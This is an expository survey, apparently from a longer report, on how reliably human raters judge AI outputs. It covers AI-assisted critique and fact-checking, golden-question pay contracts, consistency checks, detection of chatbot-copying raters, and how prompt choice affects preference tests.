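Even specialists can struggle when an answer is as demanding as their own work. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions in a field where they had published as first author, then chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The team hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and told the specialists that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

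The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. Since 120 of the claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the specialists recognised all the true claims, they caught only 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. They were therefore too trusting as well as uncertain, even though they knew the fields well and had money at stake.

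Raters have similar trouble with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps instead of writing a single answer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) examined 30 attempts that human annotators had marked as successful and classed 8 of them as failures. The sample is small, and some of the difference may come from stricter rules about what counts as success.

### Brief training and scoring guides

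Training is an obvious remedy, but a few minutes of it may achieve little. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three kinds on a related task, telling GPT-3's writing from a person's. Mechanical Turk workers without training were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The other workers received one of these forms of training:

| Training | Correct afterwards |
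|---|---|
| Advice to look for repetition and factual mistakes instead of bad grammar | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts, with the same explanations | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant gain overall, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Someone who knew the answer for one text in ten and guessed the rest would score 55% on average.

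The practice did change what workers looked at. In samples of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. Paying attention to content is a first step towards finding errors, but a machine-written text may have none, so the test is only indirect evidence about how well raters find faults.

Clark and colleagues suggest that longer training might work better. OpenAI gave its summary raters much more training but also selected them for agreement, so its records can't show how much the training helped.

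A scoring guide is meant to direct raters' attention without training them. Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers and GPT-4 to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately instead of giving one overall verdict. GPT-4's judgements improved, especially on accuracy, but the crowdworkers' did not improve significantly. We would expect this if the crowdworkers had not noticed the errors, because scoring accuracy separately doesn't help someone find a mistake.

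More detailed guides list what a good answer to each request must contain. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that LLM judges using such guides often accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, or added demands that were not in the guide, such as particular wording. The mistakes varied by model. People might misread a guide in the same ways, but the test covered only LLM judges. It remains unclear how much a detailed guide helps human raters find faults.

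### Search results without a verdict

Checking a fact means finding evidence and then deciding what it shows. AI can help find the evidence and leave the decision to the rater. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. More careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

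Crowdworkers who did their own research online were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

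Jain and colleagues then gave the workers ten different forms of help. Showing search results and quotations from sources, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped most on the difficult sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies the workers were now right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. When the workers also saw the AI's verdicts and confidence, they relied on these too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, had warned that raters who receive a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

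The workers could already search the web, so the gain came from having the AI find and select the evidence for them. As they improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that pushed them towards an answer began to make them less accurate. Practice itself therefore seems to help raters, and a developer would need to keep testing whether its experienced raters still benefit from other help.

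Giving raters more time is simpler, but it's hard to judge how much that helps on its own. Wen and colleagues used the same time limits before and after the training, so they didn't test whether longer limits would have prevented the mistakes. A study of programmers at OpenAI showed that some faults go unnoticed even in long checks.

### Written criticisms from AI

A language model can also point out possible faults directly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters at OpenAI to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms written by a language model, which they could adopt or edit. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Raters found this flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they saw the model's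 criticisms.

An improvement of that size could change which model wins a preference test. In the earlier example of a polished model and its plainer rival, the polished model would win about 54% of the votes if raters caught 27% of its errors, but only about 49% if they caught 45%.

The help also led raters to submit more invalid criticisms. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when raters worked alone and 71% when they had help, but raters with help submitted more criticisms overall. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. An invalid criticism does little harm if someone checks it, but a model can lose a vote if the rater accepts it without checking.

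*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested code review. Contractors hid bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent about 50 minutes per example trying to find them. CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write code reviews, caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did.

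McAleese and colleagues think contractors missed faults mainly because they made fewer comments when they worked alone. The contractors also didn't know some of the software libraries, and some bugs were difficult. So even the people OpenAI used to train ChatGPT missed faults because of both limited effort and limited skill.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's review, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone, but also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints. These combined reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer of both. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

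McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it criticized an answer, they showed the answer and the criticism to a second rater. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without criticisms, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

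The two percentages cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If CriticGPT reported problems in a quarter of all answers, its criticisms would have exposed serious problems in 6% of all answers, no more than an unaided second reading did. The criticisms would still save work by directing raters to the answers most likely to contain faults.

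### Whether raters copy the AI's mistakes

One objection to this help is that raters may adopt the AI's suggestions without checking them. They would then agree more with the AI and with one another, but also repeat its mistakes. A developer who looked only at agreement would think the ratings had improved.

People do copy a model's suggestions in some tasks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a 410-person experiment that gave language models' suggestions to people labelling texts with several reasonable labels. The suggestions did not make them faster, but they felt more confident and adopted the suggestions so often that the overall mix of labels changed. Language models appeared significantly more accurate when the researchers scored them against these labels. LLM judges could also appear more accurate if a developer checks them against ratings that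 people made with an LLM's help.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives an example in which four people who read the same AI criticism of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. That paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The readers of the criticism agreed more closely, but there is no evidence that their scores were more accurate, and four scores for one paper prove little. People who read the same criticism also no longer vote independently, so the usual confidence intervals will be too narrow.

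Raters' responses when the AI is wrong are a better test of whether they copy it than how often they agree with it, because a careful rater should accept a correct suggestion. The specialists in *DeepFact* first judged the claims alone, then reviewed an AI fact-checker's verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with them. The table shows what happened to the 143 hidden claims in the first round.

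| Specialist's first verdict | AI's verdict | Claims | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 valid corrections and gave up a right answer because of the AI in only 4 of 23 cases, which suggests they weren't copying it blindly. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, and two more rounds with stronger fact-checkers raised it to 90.9%. But no group took a second look without AI, so looking again may account for part of the gain.

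The specialists and the AI also did not tend to make the same mistakes. The specialists were wrong on 56 claims and the AI on 39. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 15 claims, and the actual number was 16. But the procedure sent only disagreements back for review, so nobody had a reason to reconsider those 16. Checking a random sample of claims where the person and the AI agree would reveal some of these shared mistakes.

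Experts can also ignore help. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts rejected 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They usually kept their own ratings, revising 21% of those next to a planted error and 17% of those next to a correct assessment. Experts who keep their own ratings are fairly safe from the AI's mistakes but gain little from its correct advice.

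People and AI miss some of the same faults. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested both on chains of reasoning with planted flaws, and both found missing steps the hardest to notice. When the researchers ran a model five times on each item, it caught every contradiction in all five runs, but it caught only 42% of the missing steps even once. An AI critic therefore helps least with some of the faults that people miss.

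The choice of critic can also favour one of the models in the test. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had language models check solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. Suppose models X and Y both make errors in 30% of their answers, and the critic is a version of Y. With its help, raters catch 60% of X's errors but only 40% of Y's. If they vote against an answer when they see an error only in that one, and otherwise split evenly, X will win 47% of the votes. A critic from a third developer might avoid this bias.

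It also helps to record raters' own verdicts before they see any advice, as Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues did. If some items have known answers, a developer can then count how often raters move towards a right answer and how often towards a wrong one. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on AI.

### Older results and newer models

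Developers have since replaced the models in most of these experiments. The effects that depend mainly on readers probably still apply, because newer models write at least as fluently and confidently as those tested by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji. The exact figures may no longer apply. A current model would rarely recommend ten cups of coffee a day unless someone asked it to, and raters may find its real errors harder to spot than planted ones like this. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current models.

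More recent studies of research reports and computer agents support the general finding that people approve faulty answers, and they used harder tasks than the early studies did. They provide much weaker evidence about tone or length, because they did not vary them. Clark and colleagues' training results are also specific to GPT-3, although readers who could not tell its writing from a person's are unlikely to find newer models' writing easier to identify.

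Results about AI help will probably go out of date faster. CriticGPT, which invented bugs at a high rate, was a 2024 model, and a better critic might leave contractors with few false alarms to remove. But the answers being checked have improved too. In *Hard2Verify*, all three AI checkers examined found errors more easily in answers from the weakest of the three models than in answers from the stronger two. A new critic that catches most of an old model's faults may therefore do much worse on answers from a model as strong as itself, where developers most need help.

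## Pay, checks and effort

A developer who hires raters can't see how much care went into each vote, because a careful vote and a guess look the same. If both also pay the same, the rater has a reason to hurry. The Mechanical Turk workers in the study by Askell and colleagues had this incentive. Checking every vote would mean paying for the whole job twice, so the developer can check only a sample.

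Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the developer) pays an agent (the rater) for work that depends on effort the principal can't observe. Some remedies give raters a reason to make an effort. Others only detect a lack of effort afterwards, which lets the developer clean up the data but doesn't change how raters work.

### A bonus for passing a test

Liu and colleagues analyse a contract with a base payment and a bonus. The developer hides comparisons with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary items. The developer uses the rater's answers to estimate effort and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches a pass mark. The rater knows the rules and weighs the expected pay against the effort of reading.

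Paying raters based on checks costs the developer more than paying for effort it could observe directly, because a careful rater sometimes fails a check through bad luck. People generally dislike uncertain wages, so the developer has to offer more money overall to make the job attractive.

Using more golden questions should make passing depend less on luck. Suppose a developer wants raters to read 90% of items carefully, and one rater does exactly that but guesses between two responses on the rest. If careful reading always leads to the right answer on golden questions, this rater will score 95% on average. With a pass mark of 90%, the rater will fail 7.5% of the time on a test of 20 golden questions, but only 1.1% on a test of 100.

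The longer test also lets the rater be less careful. With 100 questions, someone who reads only 87% of the items carefully will still win the bonus 94% of the time, slightly more often than the more careful rater did with 20 questions. To prevent this, the developer has to move the pass mark closer to 95%, and then careful raters start failing by bad luck again.

A test can easily distinguish someone who reads everything from someone who reads half, but not someone who reads 90% from someone who reads 87%. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect checking therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 would cut the loss by slightly more than half. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) had found that the loss shrinks exponentially if workers can choose only from a few fixed levels of effort.

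*How Humans Help LLMs*, a companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), finds that paying in proportion to the score works better in the long run. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter, and no other contract can improve on that rate. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in a pass mark, because it gives the developer clearer control over raters' effort.

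These results depend on raters disliking uncertain pay. If raters cared only about their average earnings, a suitable contract could match the ideal with any number of checks. The proofs describe how the loss shrinks as checks are added but not how large it is, so a developer can't use them to work out which contract is cheaper with 20 golden questions.

### Choosing golden questions

Golden questions need near-certain answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of two responses to "What is the history of the bed?", both reasonable accounts of beds from ancient platforms to modern mattresses. If attentive raters would split evenly over such a pair, a "wrong" answer is no evidence of low effort, and chance decides who gets the bonus.

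The questions must also look like ordinary items. A rater who can recognise them will read them carefully and guess on everything else, and the developer will pay bonuses for careless work. The set should contain between a few tens and a hundred questions, because raters can more easily exploit a small set, for example by sharing the answers.

Liu and colleagues find suitable items cheaply with a reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people will prefer. They pick the pairs on which the model is most confident, and suggest that experts then review the selection. Among the most confident tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the recorded verdict more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets. Another method is to take items from a trial run. For their text-labelling experiment, Schroeder and colleagues used four examples on which earlier raters had agreed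 very closely.

Both methods of choosing golden questions select easy ones, so the checks will miss most raters who skim. A reward model used to choose the questions may also have learned to favour longer answers. The longer answer would then be correct on most of them, and a rater who always chose it would pass.

### An experiment with hidden and obvious checks

Surveys often use a more obvious check, an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of check with 90 raters on the recruitment site Prolific. Each rater chose the safer response in nine pairs of responses to sensitive requests. Two of the nine pairs were checks.

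For 45 raters, the checks were two golden questions, which were pairs of responses chosen using the reward model. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. All the raters knew that a bonus worth half the base payment depended on the checks. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure each rater's accuracy on them.

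| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at identifying careful raters. Their result supports this only weakly, because the two differences are just four points apart. With seven pairs per rater, the margin of error on that comparison is about ten points, even if half of each group passed and half failed.

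Some careful raters may also have failed these checks. In one case, the added sentence was an instruction to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online. A rater who missed that sentence but judged both responses carefully would have chosen the safer one and failed.

Two golden questions are also very few for a real job, since a rater who always guesses has a 25% chance of passing both. A guesser would almost never pass a 20-question test with a pass mark of 90%.

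The experiment tested detection. Both groups could earn the same bonus, so it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Testing that would require a third group given the same items and no bonus.

### Asking the same question twice

Many comparisons have no right answer, so an expert usually checks a rater by judging a sample of the same items. This works badly when the two responses are close in quality. If careful people would split 60 to 40 over a pair, a careful rater and an expert will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Someone who guesses will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so the expert's verdict hardly helps to distinguish careful raters from those who guess.

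Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many items even the best possible audit would need to check on four preference datasets. On three of them, it would need 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. If a rater produces 1,000 votes a week, the experts checking the votes would have to repeat a large part of the work. The fourth dataset required far fewer items because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

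They propose showing each rater some items twice instead, and counting how often the two verdicts match. A careful rater with unusual tastes may disagree with an expert but should still agree with their own earlier verdict. In their model, the chance of a match is

P(same verdict) = 1/2 + q(1 − δ)/2

Here q is again the share of careful votes, and δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, a rater who is always careful will repeat their verdict 95% of the time, and one who always guesses will repeat it 50% of the time.

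The formula leaves out the chance that the rater is careless on the second showing. If lapses occur independently on each vote, the probability that both votes are careful is q². With δ at 0.1, a rater who is careful on 70% of votes would then repeat 72% of verdicts, and the formula would estimate that rater's q at 0.49. The formula would still rank raters correctly, but a developer who used it to set a pass mark would judge them too harshly.

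The method also needs δ to be small. Liu, Wang and colleagues set it at 0.02 in their main simulation of contracts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, raters repeated their choice only 68% of the time. If all the votes were careful, δ would be 0.64, and the check would need about seven times as many repeated items for the same precision. Some votes were probably careless, so the true δ is likely lower.

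A more serious weakness is that the model treats every careless vote as a coin flip. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will give the same verdict every time without reading either answer. The table compares four raters, with δ at 0.1 and separate lapses. It assumes that the shorter answer is correct on half of the golden questions and that the left-hand answer is also correct on half of them.

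| Rater | Repeats the same verdict | Golden questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| Guesses on 30% of items | 72% | 85% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the left-hand answer | 100% | 50% |

A bonus for consistency would favour raters who always pick the left-hand answer or the longer one over a rater who reads everything. Swapping the two answers when the pair is shown again exposes the rater who always picks the left-hand one, whose consistency falls to zero, but not the rater who picks by length. Golden questions, which have known correct answers, can catch that rater, but only if the developer deliberately includes enough on which the shorter answer is better.

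### Raters who ask a chatbot

If a rater copies a chatbot's verdicts, the developer pays human wages for an LLM's judgments, and the rater could still pass both kinds of check. The chatbot will often give the same verdict twice, and it should do well on golden questions that a reward model found easy.

The best-known early evidence is a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers used language models for tasks that involved producing text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate alongside a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

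Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a chatbot. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, so others may have missed them. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

These figures don't show how many raters use chatbots to vote. Voting takes only a click, so a rater who doesn't want to read can guess, but one who expects golden questions has a reason to use a chatbot instead. Chatbot use would also be harder to notice in votes than in written work, because the researchers in the survey relied heavily on writing style to detect it. The other common sign was unusually fast work.

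*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect verdicts copied from a chatbot when the correct answers aren't known. Counting how often raters agree does not work well, because people who copy the same chatbot agree with one another. In the preference data the study used, GPT-4's verdicts were also more closely related to people's verdicts than two experts' verdicts were to each other.

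The method gets a chatbot's verdict on every item and groups the items by that verdict. Within each group, it measures how often two raters give the same answer to the same item, then subtracts how often they give the same answer to different items.

Suppose the chatbot prefers answer A on 100 items, and people choose A on 70 of them. A careful rater might match another rater 80% of the time on the same item. On different items they would match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time, so the careful rater scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the chatbot picks A every time and matches the other rater 70% of the time on both the same item and different items, which gives a score of 0. A rater who guesses also scores 0.

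To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters in MultiPref with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, others guessed, and others usually gave the most common verdict. When comparing a real rater with a cheat, the new method gave the real rater the higher score 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best older method. The older methods did worse than chance in at least a tenth of the trials, usually because many cheats copied the same chatbot. When few did, the older methods worked about as well as the new one.

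An accuracy of 85% is high enough to decide whose work to review, but not whom to dismiss. The test may also have been easier than real life, because the simulated cheats who used GPT-4 copied it on every item. The method isn't guaranteed to catch raters who form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's. It also works less well if the developer checks for the wrong chatbot, although Zhang and colleagues suggest testing several and using each rater's lowest score. They used GPT-4 and other models that are now old, and current models' verdicts may be more or less similar to people's than those models' were.

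Some developers allow raters to use chatbots. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), raters judged some comparisons from the conversation and the two answers alone, and others with the help of search engines and leading language models. The votes made with these tools produced a better reward model. Allowing the tools makes sense when the developer wants accurate votes, but it is a problem when the goal is to learn what people prefer without AI's influence.

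### Whether money buys effort

Detecting careless raters improves effort only if raters expect to lose something when they are caught. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study of human-resources tasks by Christopher Harris, in which bonuses linked to golden questions made workers more accurate. Other evidence is less encouraging and, like Harris's study, comes from labelling work other than preference votes.

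In the largest experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people on Prolific to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. Everyone earned £1.95 for ten tables, and a randomly chosen half could also win a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. Offering the bonus did not improve accuracy.

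The bonus may have been too small. With a one in ten chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence on average, less than 4% of the base payment. Participants also had to compete for it, so they could work hard and still lose. A bonus for everyone who reaches a pass mark, as in the contract that Liu and colleagues analysed, might work better.

Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying hard and that some of the errors were too difficult. Participants caught 82% of the altered digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Extra money can't help a rater who doesn't know the rule, and the same would be true of an invented legal citation in a preference test, unless the bonus were large enough to make the rater look it up.

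Some of the earlier studies that Beck and colleagues review found that people worked harder when pay depended on performance, while others found no effect. Higher fixed pay did not consistently improve quality in those studies. Hourly wages, like those OpenAI paid its summary raters, remove the reward for rushing but do not reward careful reading.

The design of the task can also discourage effort. Some of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others. A preference test could produce a similar bias if it asked for a written explanation only when a rater chose "both are bad". Asking for an explanation of every verdict would avoid this bias, though raters might then write less carefully.

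Tiredness is another reason for poor votes, and a bonus may not fix it. Participants in the emissions study spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have been getting tired, but they may also have been getting faster with practice, or the first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may have taken longer to check. Time spent had almost no direct correlation with accuracy, although slower participants were somewhat more accurate once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

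Checking raters only after they have finished can be expensive. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 workers but still paid them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students in a small pilot cost $68.75 per 100 examples, less than the crowdworkers once the discarded answers were counted.

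## The rater as author of the test: creativity in writing prompts

In a live chat, the rater writes the prompts and judges the answers. Pay and checks may make raters read more carefully, but that doesn't help much if both models answer the prompt equally well. Creativity is the least tested of the three traits that Anthropic named. Most of the evidence concerns the prompts themselves, or how people judge creative work, rather than the people who write prompts for preference tests.

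### Two prompts

Suppose a rater asks two models for a short email declining a meeting. Both write polite emails of almost the same quality. Another rater asks for a three-course dinner for six that costs under £40, is safe for a guest with a nut allergy and doesn't need an oven. The better model meets all the conditions, while the weaker one suggests a baked almond tart, which contains nuts and needs an oven.

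Say the better model wins 80% of votes on prompts like the dinner and 50% on prompts like the email. If a share d of the prompts are like the dinner,

win rate = 0.5 + 0.3d

If half of the prompts are like the dinner prompt, the better model wins 65% of the time, and detecting its lead takes about 117 votes by Lee's rule of thumb. If only a tenth are, it wins 53% of the time, and detecting its lead takes about 2,900 votes.

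Dull prompts therefore have the same effect on the win rate as coin flips. They can also make a careful rater look careless, because if a developer shows the rater the same two emails again, the rater has little reason to give the same verdict.

Opening greetings are an example of dull prompts. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with pairs of Facebook's models and choose the better of two replies at every turn. The first message was always "Hi!". The model the researchers expected to be better won close to half the votes in the first turn or two, and usually more later. Leaving out the first turn raised its win rate from 63% to 67% against one rival and from 80% to 82% against another.

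The larger model's win rate against a much smaller model rose from 48% to 52%. It had done badly on the first turn, perhaps because it seldom returned a greeting. With around 230 votes per comparison, neither figure differs reliably from 50%. Smith and colleagues suggest that greetings are hard to judge, though a better model's advantage may also build up over a conversation.

In their tests of harmlessness, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the more harmful of two replies and continue the conversation from it, so a resourceful tester could lead the model step by step into harmful answers. Someone who only typed insults might never get those answers. Instructions can give testers some of the ideas they lack. Smith and colleagues mention earlier researchers who steered testers away from profanity and towards open questions on sensitive topics.

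### Separability

Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, propose a way to estimate how useful a prompt will be before anyone votes on it. They collect five answers from each model and have a program score how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1. They then average the similarity among model A's own answers (S_AA), among model B's own answers (S_BB), and between A's answers and B's (S_AB). The measure is

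separability = max(S_AA, S_BB) − S_AB

The table shows three invented cases.

| Prompt | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email that both models write in nearly the same way | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| A poem that each model writes differently every time | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A dinner that A always plans well, while B's menus vary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

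The email scores low because the models' answers are nearly the same, while the poem scores low because each model's answers vary so much that the winner may depend on which two answers the rater sees.

To test the measure, Ghosh and colleagues hired 30 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying task. Each worker read a news article or a dialogue and compared five pairs of summaries of it, with new summaries from the same two models in each pair. The researchers called a set of five verdicts inconsistent if the worker had chosen each model at least once. Most sets were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or lower. At around 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent, whichever models the workers compared.

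Requiring a worker to pick the same model in all five pairs is a strict standard. Ignoring ties, someone who prefers model A's summary 80% of the time will still produce an inconsistent set 67% of the time, compared with 94% for a worker who guesses. An inconsistent set is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

Separability measures how different the answers are, not how good they are. It predicts only whether one person will keep choosing the same model. Two people can each be perfectly consistent yet prefer opposite models, and Ghosh and colleagues expected some such disagreement even at high separability.

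A prompt can also become less useful for comparing models as they improve. The news articles had been useful for comparing older summarisation programs, but they barely distinguished GPT-3.5 from Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Both models are now old, so a prompt that distinguished them may not distinguish current ones.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried a version of Elo scoring in which a vote on a prompt with separability 0.7 counts about six times as much as a vote on a prompt with 0.1. They call the results a pilot and warn that filtering out all the low-scoring prompts could bias a test. If most people want short polite emails, it is useful to know that two models write them equally well.

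### Inventive prompts without a clear winner

An imaginative prompt can produce very different answers and still not show which model is better. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven English and psychology students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories. The stories came from 20 premises, mostly popular suggestions from a Reddit writing forum. Any two readers agreed 54% of the time on average across six questions about each pair, with an alpha of 0.07. Readers chose GPT-5's stories over GPT-4o's in 60 to 63% of votes and DeepSeek-R1's over DeepSeek-V3's in 43%, but none of these results differed reliably from 50%.

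The paper attributes the disagreement to differences in taste. The readers seem to have made an effort, typically spending about two to seven minutes on a pair. The "reasoning" models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to work through problems before answering. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, and another 37%. Two people who were guessing would be unlikely to differ that much.

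The paper also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed as a sign that they recognised a clear difference when there was one. This is weaker evidence, because seven readers guessing at random would all agree on an average of one pair in 64 on any one question.

Everyone worked from the same premises, so the study can't show whether a better prompt writer would have got a clearer result. But it suggests originality is not enough. The dinner request isn't especially original, but it separates two models because it sets conditions a reader can check. Knowing where models tend to fail may matter more than having unusual ideas.

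### Prompts that change the winner

Dull prompts only shrink one model's lead over another, but a different selection of prompts can reverse it. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, almost all with technical backgrounds, about how they test models informally. Of these, 82% had done such testing, most commonly by giving models tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. People with different jobs will therefore tend to set different tests.

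Itzhak and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 100 short programming problems as each of four imagined users might have asked them. As a control, they reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. LLM judges chose between the answers from each user's point of view, except that correct code always beat incorrect code. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model.

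| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The likely reason is that GPT-5.1 gives short answers unless someone asks for more, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things like a tutor. GPT-OSS-20B's answers to the original problems therefore suit a beginner better, even though the problems don't mention one. When the prompt asks for an explanation for a beginner, GPT-5.1 provides it. A bare question tests a model's default style, so raters who want to test how well it adapts have to describe what they need.

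The size of these swings is much less certain than their direction. Graduate students mostly agreed with the LLM judges on the original problems, but a small check on the rewritten ones was inconclusive. LLM judges can also be far more one-sided than people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, an LLM judge favoured the reasoning model in 98% of pairs, while readers gave it 55% of their votes. The effect also varied between models. When two sizes of the model Qwen3 were compared, rewriting the problems for a beginner left the larger one's win rate at 54%.

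### Whether good writers are good judges

Bai and colleagues conjectured that crowdworkers who wrote well and held more interesting conversations would also be better judges of the replies. The idea appealed partly because writing was easier to spot-check than votes. The crowdworkers' 63% agreement with Anthropic's researchers is an average for the whole group, so it can't show whether the better writers were also the better judges.

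Raters who write creative prompts may also be better judges of the answers, since writing and judging both draw on language skills, and someone who takes trouble over a question may also take trouble over the answers. But a person with interesting ideas can still miss a false claim, as the specialists in *DeepFact* often did in their own fields.

Psychologists have studied a related question using people's ideas instead of chatbots' answers. Benedek, Nordtvedt and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of creativity evaluation skills*, developed a test for admitting trainee teachers, who had to label 72 ideas as common, inappropriate or creative. More creative people judged the ideas more accurately. Openness to experience, intelligence and language competence also predicted better judgement, partly because people with these traits were less inclined to underrate ideas.

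In *Assessing Raters* (Ceh, Edelmann and colleagues, 2021), 166 untrained raters judged responses to a task in which people think of new uses for everyday objects. The study measured the raters' discernment, their ability to tell creative responses from uncreative ones. Raters with more creative potential, more creative achievements and greater openness were more discerning. So were those who spent longer on the ratings or were more motivated.

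These results lend some support to the conjecture, but they also suggest another explanation for any link between writing and judging. Motivation may lead workers both to write better conversations and to read replies more carefully. If so, choosing good writers would still produce better votes, but only while those workers stayed motivated.

Recognising a clever use for a brick also takes different skills from noticing an invented reference in a chatbot's answer. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* (Skurnik and Kenett, 2026) describes earlier research in which people gave more weight to originality in abstract tasks and to usefulness in practical ones. Many requests to chatbots are practical, so being good at recognising originality may not help raters much.

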